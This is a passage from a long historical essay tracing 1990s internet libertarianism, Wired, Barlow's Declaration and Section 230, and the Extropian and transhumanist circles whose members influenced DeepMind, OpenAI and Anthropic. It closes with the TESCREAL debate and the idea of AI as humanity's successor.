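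Demand also changed. Utilities built less new capacity overall later in the 1970s than forecasts from 1972 had predicted, so some would have cancelled reactors under any rules. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that reactor costs had risen much less in many other countries and had fallen in some. The American experience was therefore not inevitable, but those countries differed from the United States in their industries and building methods as well as their regulations.

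Later American projects do not settle the argument. After Congress offered new subsidies in 2005, companies began building four reactors and abandoned two. The other two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024 after the project's cost rose from $14 billion to more than $30 billion. AIER (2026), a free-market institute that might be expected to blame regulators, attributes the industry's poor record to technological complexity as well as government policy, and wants to end the subsidies.

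The accelerationists are right that refusing a technology can kill people, and that the victims of coal smoke are easy to overlook because no single accident kills them. But this argument does not justify Plowshare, which had no comparable benefit to weigh against its fallout. Distillations argues that Plowshare's scientists led the public to distrust them by playing down the hazards, and that the opposition they provoked strengthened the environmental movement. If so, the AEC's own promotion caused some of the caution that accelerationists blame for holding back reactors.

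## Internet libertarianism in the 1990s

The military research that produced America's nuclear bombs also helped create the computer, and many student protesters of the 1960s distrusted both. But by the 1990s, a group of writers, campaigners and investors around San Francisco believed that computer networks would free people from large institutions, above all from government. They had a magazine, *Wired*, and a civil-liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), and they found allies in Congress.

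### From the communes to *Wired*

Turner (2006) partly accepts the familiar explanation that big business took over the hippies' ideals, but argues in *From counterculture to cyberculture* that the two sides had more in common from the start. Scientists, soldiers and technicians in the weapons laboratories of the Second World War and the Cold War had worked together with little regard for rank. They had also begun to describe machines, living things and whole societies as systems for passing on information, an approach called cybernetics.

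Turner distinguishes the young people who marched and organised from a group he calls the New Communalists, who had given up on politics. Between 1967 and 1970, tens of thousands of people set out to found communes. They hoped to change society by changing their own minds, using small-scale tools from axes and hoes to slide projectors and LSD. They had grown up under the threat of nuclear war, and they found comfort in the cybernetic picture of the world as one web of information.

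Stewart Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 as a guide to tools and books for people who wanted to live independently, including those in communes. In 1985 he gathered many of his contacts on the WELL, an early online discussion service. Several of them helped to create *Wired* in 1993, including the technology investor Esther Dyson, the former Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow, and Kevin Kelly, who became the magazine's executive editor. Most of the communes had broken up long before then, but the habit of looking to tools instead of politics had survived.

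The same habit made free markets attractive to people who would once have disliked them. In *That Deep Romantic Chasm* (1999), Streeter asks why faith in markets had come to seem "even a little bit thrilling" and finds part of the answer in the careers of Brand and another computer visionary, Ted Nelson.

### The Californian Ideology and its critics

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two lecturers at the University of Westminster in London, gave this mixture its lasting name in *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995). They described it as a blend of hippie individualism, free-market economics and technological determinism. Some believers expected an electronic meeting place where everyone could speak freely and share information, while others expected an electronic marketplace where everyone could become an entrepreneur. Barbrook and Cameron argued that belief in unstoppable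 technology let people avoid choosing between the two.

Barbrook and Cameron thought the Californian Ideology suited skilled workers in computing and the media, whom they called the "virtual class". These people earned well and controlled their own hours, but they worked on short contracts with no security. The ideology let them see themselves as rebels and future business owners. Barbrook and Cameron warned that it would divide society into the "information-rich" and the "information-poor", since telephone companies had little reason to connect poor districts.

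Barbrook and Cameron based "The Californian Ideology" mostly on reading. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that they were too busy setting up a master's course to do research in California, and that they wrote the essay partly to promote the course. The essay is therefore better evidence of what *Wired* printed than of what programmers believed.

*Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) collects the replies to the essay "The Californian Ideology". *Wired*'s founder, Louis Rossetto, called the essay an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk". He argued that rich early customers pay high prices for new technology and so make it cheap for everyone else. Jeffrey Kaplan, who had belonged to the counterculture, objected that most of its members had never been utopian about technology. The game designer Celia Pearce accepted the essay's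 analysis but said that the "virtual class" took great personal risks and shared what it learned.

Rossetto was largely right about prices, and internet access spread much further down the income scale than Barbrook and Cameron feared. Kaplan's objection is also strong, but Turner's later research answers it by tracing the ideology to the New Communalists rather than the counterculture as a whole. The essay's weakest passage attributes the search for artificial intelligence to rich white Californians' wish for mechanical slaves, an accusation about motives for which Barbrook and Cameron gave no evidence.

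### Public money and the original network

Barbrook and Cameron's claims about government support were better founded. They pointed out that IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the Defense Department, and that decades of military orders had paid for much of Silicon Valley. When Japanese companies threatened the American microchip industry, its libertarian executives joined a government-sponsored cartel.

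Governments funded much of the internet's early development. The Pentagon's research agency paid for its forerunner, the ARPANET, which began running in 1969. The National Science Foundation paid for a main long-distance network that linked American universities, and closed it only in 1995, when private companies could carry the traffic. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments.

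As a student, Marc Andreessen wrote Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, with Eric Bina at a publicly funded computing centre at the University of Illinois. He later said that private industry would not have done it, or at least not for years. In 1994 he co-founded Netscape to sell a browser of his own. Taxpayers had funded the early research but owned no shares in the company, which investors valued at nearly $3 billion on its first day of trading in August 1995.

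A libertarian can reply that the state should pay for basic research and then stop intervening, which is roughly what it did. Barbrook and Cameron preferred the French model. France's national telephone company gave away terminals for its Minitel network, so enough people used it to make online services worth offering. But Minitel remained mostly French, and companies elsewhere built on the American network. In the preface to *The Internet Revolution* (Barbrook and Cameron, 2015), Barbrook conceded that this was *Wired*'s most convincing argument.

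### The "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age"

In August 1994 four writers tried to turn the new optimism into a programme for government: Dyson, the futurist Alvin Toffler, the free-market writer George Gilder and George Keyworth, who had been Ronald Reagan's science adviser. Their *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) opened with the claim that "the central event of the 20th century is the overthrow of matter".

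Their argument depends on Toffler's division of history into three waves, in which the main source of wealth was first land, then factories, and then knowledge. Factories make identical goods in bulk, so they suit standard rules and central control. In the third wave, they argued, people need knowledge fitted to their own circumstances, and society becomes too complex for any central planner to manage. Government would therefore shrink, perhaps by half or more.

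They cited the personal computer as proof. In 1980 IBM had more than half of the world computer market. Dozens of small companies then overtook the established ones, in a business that moved too fast for government to control "even had it been paying attention". They called this "dynamic competition", in which a new product replaces an old one instead of just selling for less. They wanted to end price controls on telephones and cable television as quickly as possible and rely on antitrust law, which restrains monopolies.

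The computer example is a good one, but regulators also helped. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made AT&T, the telephone monopoly, let customers connect other companies' equipment to its lines. That decision made it easier for people to plug in the modems they later used to get online.

Dyson and her co-authors were also less hostile to government than their admirers sometimes were. They thought the transition would need more government activity than at any time since the New Deal, mainly to define property rights. They were less consistent about competition, praising it at length but then calling efforts to stop cable and telephone companies from joining forces "socially elitist". The published text left the amount blank in its complaint that price limits had confiscated "$___ billion" from cable owners.

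In *Save the Wave*, a contemporary critique, Dan Carol called their philosophy "Libertarian-Lite" and objected to the promise that the third wave would free people "apparently inevitably". The text he criticized does treat the new age as certain, with only the transition left to fight over. Hubbert had described the coming of a planned economy in much the same way in the Technocrats' textbook.

### Barlow's Declaration

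Barlow went further. On 8 February 1996, President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online. Barlow was at the World Economic Forum, a yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Even among these leaders, his ideas were less strange than they sound. *Wired*'s publisher, also a guest, recalled in the Cato Institute's *cyberspace vs state* that the conference opened with a session on whether the nation-state was obsolete.

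Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He gave several reasons:

- Governments need the consent of the governed, and the people of cyberspace had never given theirs.
- Cyberspace lies within no country's borders.
- States keep order by physical force, which cannot reach a place without bodies.
- Anyone can copy ideas endlessly at no cost, so laws about property do not fit them.
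- The people online already had unwritten rules and would solve their own problems, guided by the Golden Rule.

The argument about force fails by Barlow's own account, because he told governments that people online would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". Governments can use force against the people who write messages and the computers that store them, since both are physically located in some country. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi objects, and Yahoo soon banned most such sales altogether. Barlow also predicted that online border controls in China and elsewhere would work only "for a small time", but China still blocks much of the foreign internet thirty years later.

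The argument from consent is harder to dismiss, since Congress was making rules for a medium that few of its members used. But the argument applies equally to the telephone, and most internet users could already vote in some country. Barlow was right about copying. Twenty years later, he told Wired in *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* that BitTorrent, a file-sharing method with no central owner, had outlasted every Hollywood effort to stop it.

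### Gingrich and the foundation

The "Magna Carta" came from the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank founded in 1993. Reason's *Future Tense* describes it as "Newt-affiliated", after Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in January 1995. Gingrich, a friend of Toffler's, liked to talk about the future, and journalists called him a "techno-freak" for it.

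Tax-deductible donations funded the Progress & Freedom Foundation, and American law did not require it to publish the donors' names. Its later supporters included AT&T, Comcast, Microsoft and Verizon. The foundation also gave industry executives a platform. The programme for its 2005 summit in Aspen listed William Barr of Verizon and the head of the internet telephone company Vonage on a panel about rewriting communications law.

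Its call to let cable and telephone companies cooperate would have suited such backers. But Toffler had published his theory of the three waves in 1980, long before the foundation existed. Corporate money can better explain why the ideas reached Congress in a form useful to telephone companies than where they came from.

The foundation also sponsored a college course that Gingrich taught. In January 1997 the House reprimanded him and ordered him to pay $300,000 because he had not taken proper legal advice about using tax-exempt money for the course and had given investigators false information. The tax authorities later cleared the foundation.

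### Which laws the ideas shaped

Crick (2017), in *21st anniversary of “A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace”*, calls the Telecommunications Act of 1996 the first significant overhaul of American telecommunications law in more than sixty years. Most of it was a bargain between industries. Congress gave something to local telephone companies that wanted to sell long-distance calls, long-distance companies that wanted local customers, and cable companies that wanted an end to price limits. The act also removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own, after which Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to more than 1,200. Broadcasters had lobbied to remove the limit, and they had reason to want this without any theory of cyberspace.

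Congress rejected one of the foundation's main requests by generally barring local telephone and cable companies from buying each other or forming joint ventures in the same area.

These ideas most clearly influenced Section 230 of the law. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's libel because it removed some offensive posts and so acted like a publisher. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Two members of the House, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote an amendment to reverse this. It bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write, while letting the service remove posts it finds objectionable. The law declares a national policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Online services wanted the protection for business reasons,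 but the optimism of the time did much to shape the wording and win support from both parties.

Barlow's Declaration attacked the Act that contained this protection because of its indecency rules, which Gingrich had also opposed as a violation of free speech. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on the day Clinton signed the Act, with Barlow's EFF among the plaintiffs. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main rules as unconstitutional, so the most important victory for online freedom in those years came from a government court.

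The libertarians usually lost when they faced a richer lobby. Barlow and the "Magna Carta" predicted that copyright would matter less, but in 1998 film, music and software companies persuaded Congress to strengthen it. The new law made it illegal to break the digital locks on films and music, even for some uses that copyright otherwise allowed.

Section 230 let websites host millions of strangers' opinions without checking each one first, but it also hurt some people. In April 1995 an anonymous user of America Online advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, which had killed 168 people, and gave the telephone number of a Seattle man, Kenneth Zeran. Zeran had nothing to do with the ads, but he received death threats for weeks. He sued America Online for being slow to remove the posts, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected the company.

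### The crash and what remained

Investors lost money on the optimism. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell from 5,048 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114 on 9 October 2002, a loss of 78 per cent. About $5 trillion of market value disappeared. The Nasdaq did not close above its old peak until 2015. Gilder had recommended the fibre-optic company Global Crossing to readers of his investment newsletter. The company went bankrupt in January 2002, and he lost most of his own money and some of his readers' money.

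In a 2022 editorial for *Wired*, which Sterling (2022) reposted in *Well, so long, "California Ideology"*, its editor Gideon Lichfield cited the crash as a case where a wave of failed companies laid the groundwork for a lasting change. The cables stayed in the ground, and later companies used them cheaply.

The prediction about competition turned out worse. Dyson and her co-authors wrote that "inexpensive knowledge destroys economies-of-scale", but in many online businesses the opposite happened. When another copy of a product costs almost nothing to make, one company can serve the whole world, and people join the network their friends already use. Google now handles roughly nine in ten web searches, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had illegally protected its monopoly. Much earlier, after Microsoft began giving away a rival browser with Windows, Andreessen's company, Netscape, asked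 the Justice Department for help, and the government sued Microsoft in 1998.

Governments also used the network to watch people. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency collected data from the largest American internet companies, which said they handed it over only when the law required. This was easier because a few large companies held so much personal information.

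The late scholar David Golumbia blamed the libertarian ideas of the 1990s for much of the modern internet. A review, *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, objects that he failed to distinguish activists from corporations. A 2006 lawsuit supports this objection, since an activist group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued AT&T for helping the National Security Agency copy internet traffic.

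Users have gained a great deal. The "Magna Carta" counted 2.2 million computers on the internet in 1994, and well over five billion people use it now. In 2019 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers estimated from surveys that the typical American user would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, and about $8,400 to give up email. The figures are rough, because people answering such questions do not have to give anything up. But most of these services are free to users, so ordinary economic statistics miss much of their value.

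### From the internet to AI

Andreessen is the most direct link between this period and AI companies. He became rich from Netscape and in 2009 co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral. Peter Thiel's and Elon Musk's online payment companies merged in 2000 into what became PayPal, which Thiel had hoped would weaken governments' control over money. Both men were among the first backers of OpenAI in 2015, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

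Internet libertarianism influenced AI development more through people and money than through its texts. Neither Barlow nor any of the four "Magna Carta" writers founded a leading AI company, and Andreessen, Thiel and Musk signed neither Barlow's declaration nor the "Magna Carta". The Extropians, whom Barbrook and Cameron mentioned in passing as a "cult", had closer ties to the early discussion of AI. But people still use the older arguments. USC finds a revival of 1990s techno-libertarianism in today's scepticism about rules for AI, and Disconnect, a newsletter hostile to the industry, describes Andreessen's 2023 manifesto as the old faith in technology and markets with a threat added.

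Several of the movement's best-known writers later changed their minds. Brand told the *New Yorker* in 2018 that his generation had not understood what government did, and that he now thought it crucial. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer from the same circle, became a leading critic of social media companies. Dyson became the first chair of ICANN, the private body that manages internet addresses under an arrangement with the American government, in 1998. Barlow, who died in 2018, kept his hopes but admitted that freedom online "wasn't a slam dunk" and needed activists to defend it. In his editorial, Lichfield wrote that *Wired* had been wrong to think technology itself was the solution.

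In a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, Peter Thiel wrote that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible", and he looked to cyberspace, outer space and settlements at sea for an escape from politics.

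## Extropians and transhumanists, and their path into AI companies

Peter Thiel's wish to escape from politics was already familiar in California. The Extropians, a libertarian group that formed there in the late 1980s, wanted to escape governments, ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. They never had many members, but several people who argued on their mailing list in the 1990s later shaped the debate about artificial intelligence, and one of them helped a leading AI company find its first investors.

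### Huxley's new belief

The biologist Julian Huxley gave the word "transhumanism" its modern sense. In a 1957 essay, reprinted as *Transhumanism* (Huxley, 2015), he compared humanity to a man suddenly appointed "managing director" of evolution, who had not asked for the job and could not refuse it. He thought most people developed only a small fraction of their abilities. He also thought science had already convinced the poor that nobody need go hungry, and he expected people to demand a fuller mental life next. He believed the species could then "transcend itself" as a whole, not only through a few gifted individuals.

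Huxley proposed mostly social methods, such as better education, handsome towns and training in spiritual experience, and did not mention computers or immortality. But he also wrote that society must aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity", and called for a policy to check population growth. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia. Some critics of AI companies now treat this link to eugenics as a clue to what the companies are doing.

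### The Extropian Principles

Max More, an Englishman who had changed his surname from O'Connor, did most to turn transhumanism into a movement. The Observer (1995) reported that its members had their own T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with both people reaching for the sky. Their own vocabulary included "cryocrastination", which meant putting off arrangements to have one's body frozen after death.

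More posted a statement of the group's shared beliefs, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), to the mailing list that July. He used "extropy" to mean a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality and growth, which Extropians tried to increase. To do so, they supported research on ageing, freezing the dead in case medicine could one day revive them, and "uploading", or moving a personality from the brain into a more durable body. More expected people to eventually merge with their machines.

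Max More's politics rested on "spontaneous order", the unplanned kind that arises in a market. He wanted society to move beyond tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism and democracy, towards independent agents who would coordinate through trade. He had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control by self-proclaimed experts", so he would have rejected Howard Scott's Technate. He kept revising the Extropian Principles. *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". In *Re* (More, 2000), a reply to the mailing list, he said he had dropped "Boundless Expansion" because it made many people think of paving over the universe.

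More argued that people who experiment on themselves should judge the dangers for themselves and blame nobody else for the results. That position is consistent for someone taking an untested drug, but it offers little guidance on a technology that could injure people who never agreed to the experiment. On that subject, he said only that Extropians favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but would not stifle progress.

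### The proactionary principle

In 2004 More proposed the proactionary principle in opposition to the precautionary principle, which Andreessen also rejects. More objected that regulators who follow the precautionary principle count the harm a new technology may do but overlook the harm of going without it. For example, if they delay a good drug by five years, the patients who die waiting for it do not appear in any accident report.

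He therefore valued the freedom to innovate for its own sake and put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. He thought they should rely on scientific evidence rather than public alarm, count the benefits a restriction would sacrifice, and choose measures in proportion to the size and likelihood of the harm.

This works best where people can learn from failure, as when they withdraw a bad drug. A longer version of the principle prioritized irreversible harms over temporary ones, but also immediate threats over distant ones and likely threats over unlikely ones. In 2004 a catastrophe caused by AI looked irreversible, distant and uncertain, so More's rule about irreversible harms raised its priority while the other two rules lowered it.

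### Three versions of the Singularity

More wrote that some Extropians expected a Singularity, beyond which nobody could foresee events. The word covers at least three different ideas.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, described the first in 1965 without using the word. Designing machines is a mental task, so a machine better than people at every mental task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, progress slows down instead.

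Vernor Vinge, who gave the singularity its name, argued that people cannot predict what minds greater than their own will do, so forecasts fail once such minds appear. In a 1993 paper, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards.

Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as a "future period" in which technology changes so quickly that it permanently transforms human life (quoted in Torres 2026, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*), and he predicted it for 2045. His forecast requires only that the steady exponential growth in computing continue, whereas Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can redesign itself. Falling chip prices are therefore much stronger evidence for Kurzweil's trend than for Good's explosion.

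### How the hope produced the fear

Three members of the mailing list had a lasting influence on AI. Robin Hanson, an economist, wrote for the group's magazine about betting markets that would settle scientific disputes. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school early, joined the list as a teenager. In 2000 he and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute to build superhuman AI as soon as possible.

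Within a few years, Yudkowsky had decided that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless its builders first learned how to give it the right goals. He shifted the institute's work to that problem. In 2006 he began writing with Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and his essays there became the founding texts of the rationalist community.

Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this change. Early transhumanists thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI would lead to a posthuman future but could also destroy the world. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in *Wired* that people give up the most dangerous research. Bostrom and Yudkowsky rejected this because it meant giving up the future they hoped for. They looked instead for a way to build the technology safely, and so helped create the field of AI safety.

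In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". Torres says it means any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. Bostrom's definition is broader, covering anything that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. But Torres's reading has some basis, because one of Bostrom's categories of existential risk was a world in which people survive but never become posthuman.

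The fear of AI came from the same small group as the hope for it. In 1996 More had accused environmentalists of issuing "irresponsible doomsday predictions". Less than ten years later, members of his Extropian mailing list were making a doomsday prediction about AI. They feared AI because they believed it could become superhuman, so engineers who thought that impossible had no reason to share the fear.

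### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Posting on the Extropian mailing list did not necessarily lead to work on AI. Hal Finney, for example, was a member who worked on digital money and received the first bitcoin payment in 2009. To show that the movement influenced AI companies, a historian needs evidence that a particular person acted on its ideas or used its contacts.

Transhumanists influenced the thinking of one of DeepMind's founders and helped the company get early funding. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg has said that reading Kurzweil led him to expect human-level AI by about 2028. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, where Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Thiel had given well over a million dollars to the Singularity Institute and supported the summit, its annual conference. His investment firm then became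 one of DeepMind's first backers.

For OpenAI, the evidence comes mostly from what its founders wrote. In early 2015 Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog, and Elon Musk had praised it the year before. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted such companies to stop, but the earlier posts support the claim. Musk was also motivated by Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because he did not want one company to control the technology.

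Anthropic's founders had closer personal ties to the movement. According to a *New York Times* profile that Torres quotes, Dario Amodei told a friend at Princeton in 2007 that Kurzweil's Singularity could arrive in their lifetimes. 虎嗅网's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a hostile article on a Chinese business site, describes the years that followed. In 2008 Amodei discovered GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, and a year later he donated $10,000 through it to an African health charity. The two later shared a house in San Francisco, and Karnofsky married Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky also ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruism. In 2015 it published a report on AI risk with Amodei as a scientific adviser. Daniela then recommended her brother to Greg Brockman at OpenAI.

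Amodei and his sister founded Anthropic four weeks after he left OpenAI, according to Estadão's *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had funded Yudkowsky's work, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. 虎嗅网 likens this history to the way an occult racial doctrine reached Heinrich Himmler, but the comparison adds nothing to the dates and sums of money.

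Amodei's later actions are better evidence that the ideas influenced him than the shared house, which shows only acquaintance. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that he had Anthropic's economists model the effect of the Singularity on American output and unemployment. One employee said the Singularity was always on his mind. He has also criticised "quasi-religious" thinking about AI, so he accepted the movement's central forecast but not its whole outlook.

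The network supplied much less of the technology. University researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton developed neural networks over several decades, and engineers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Google and Facebook built large AI laboratories of their own, and the Chinese company DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) is too broad in claiming that every major company in the race "directly emerged" from the movement.

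Torres also writes that the companies' founders wanted to realise a techno-utopian vision, and that profit became important only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The claim about their original motives fits OpenAI, which began as a non-profit. But 2022 is too late, because DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 and OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019.

### The TESCREAL argument

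Torres belonged to this movement from 2009 to 2019 and worked as a research assistant on one of Kurzweil's books. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that seven currents form what they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and modern cosmists want people or their descendants to spread through space.

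Gebru and Torres argue that the case for building AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their case, which has five main premises:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other currents are closely tied to it.
2. The currents share many members, and they share a belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom.
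3. Their members also share the prejudices of the old eugenicists, including a fixation on IQ.
4. Billionaires who hold these views, among them Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Marc Andreessen, have put tens of billions of dollars behind them, and this has driven the race to build AGI.
5. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it is for.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop pursuing AGI and build systems for well-defined tasks. They also argue that companies use talk of extinction to avoid answering for present harms, such as the treatment of workers and the environmental damage from large models.

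The fifth premise is an engineering claim that does not depend on the other four. A hospital can check whether a program reads X-rays correctly, but it cannot check every use of a system that answers any question. A defender of AGI can reply that hospitals also hire doctors without testing them on every future patient, and rely on samples and supervision instead. This is reasonable only if the supervisors can recognise a mistake, which becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than they are.

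### The dispute about eugenics

Eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century as an attempt to improve human heredity by influencing who had children. Governments later sterilised many people by force. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave and date a second to the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation. They doubt the claim by supporters of the second wave that they have nothing to do with the first.

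The most important link in this line of descent, from Huxley to the Extropians, is weak. Huxley was a eugenicist and popularised the word "transhumanism", but More's 1996 text does not mention him. More recommended several dozen books to new Extropians, including works by Ayn Rand and Alvin Toffler, but none by Huxley. On this evidence, the Extropians shared a word and a broad ambition with him. More also rejected the coercion that made the first wave so terrible, even for the "good of the whole".

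Even a firmer historical link to eugenics would prove little about the present. Scientists still use correlation, a statistical idea that Galton introduced, despite his views on breeding. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, objected that transhumanism also has a left-wing history, which the bundle hides.

Gebru and Torres have better evidence about attitudes. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. When the email resurfaced in January 2023, he apologised and called it disgusting, but would not say whether he thought genes contribute to differences between groups. Gebru and Torres also point to support within these communities for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about intelligence and race.

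Gebru and Torres also have a serious answer to More's point about coercion. Parents who freely choose an embryo for its expected intelligence may still be ranking people as Galton did. But Gebru and Torres call such views "widespread", and remarks by a few prominent men do not show how common they are among the many thousands of people who work on AI. A survey could test the claim. Biased AI systems are poor evidence for it, because a model can pick up prejudice from its training data whatever its builders think.

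### Shared premises and opposite aims

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of the second premise. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen says people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of patients it could have saved. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

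Brennan objects that Torres too readily infers people's beliefs from the premises they share. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven currents. Members of the bundle also disagree about AGI development, which the bundle is supposed to explain. If the same ideology produces both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, it can't be used to predict whether someone who holds it will try to build AGI or ban it.

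Brennan also doubts that the movement is dangerous. Torres cites disturbing thought experiments about sacrificing some people to benefit many others. Brennan answers that moral philosophers of every school use such examples, and that the conduct Torres complains of is largely fundraising, advising governments and learning to talk to journalists. The hardest case for Brennan is Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who stole billions from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange. Brennan replies that other effective altruists all condemned the fraud. Bankman-Fried's case still gives some support to the fourth premise, because his companies invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022.

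Torres has denied claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the seven currents belongs to the TESCREAL bundle. In their paper, Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not hold these views, but say that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. By November 2026 Torres was using "TESCREAL" for the "dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley". Maréchal (2026) adopts the thesis in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* and adds that critics who dislike the acronym can use another name, such as Douglas Rushkoff's "The Mindset".

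This deals with Brennan's complaint about individuals, but it makes the thesis harder to test. A worldview held by a whole industry will appear in the biography of nearly every founder, whether or not it influenced a particular decision. The thesis holds up best as the narrower claim that a few people from this circle convinced the founders of three important companies that superhuman AI was possible and urgent, and helped one of those companies find funding.

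Much of Brennan's reply attacks Torres's earlier calls to halt technological innovation and end economic growth. Brennan thinks doing so would kill premature babies and disabled people who depend on machines. Those objections don't show that Torres is wrong about who started the AI race. Brennan also calls the dispute between Torres and the longtermists a disagreement about facts. That is true of their dispute over how likely AI is to cause extinction, but no fact can settle whether a world of posthumans would be good.

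### AI as humanity's successor

Most Extropians wanted to become posthuman themselves. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit its knowledge and eventually take its place. On this view, a mind's value does not depend on biology, and people should be glad if machines surpass them, as good parents are when their children do. Max More placed the book among the first ten a new Extropian should read.

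The comparison with children fails if the machines share none of their makers' values or feel nothing. Some supporters therefore speak of a "worthy successor", a phrase Maréchal quotes with horror. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argued in 2023 that people should prepare for succession to AI and not resist it. Musk says that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first, and that this quarrel helped persuade him to back OpenAI.

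Musk's position has become less clear. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found the post terrifying and read it as a wish to replace people with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk was talking about a successor species, and asked Andreessen whether he agreed. Musk did not say what should happen to people afterwards, so the post is better evidence that he now accepts this role for humans than that he wants humanity to disappear.

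Torres applies the charge of pro-extinctionism much more widely, arguing that AI aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would probably end the human species. One of Torres's examples is Scott Alexander, a rationalist writer who wants scientists to have time to make superhuman AI safe but thinks a permanent ban would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Yet in Torres's account, such an AI would transform only "those who want to be transformed". Calling this view "pro-extinctionist" groups people who hope everyone will have a choice with people who would accept everyone's death.

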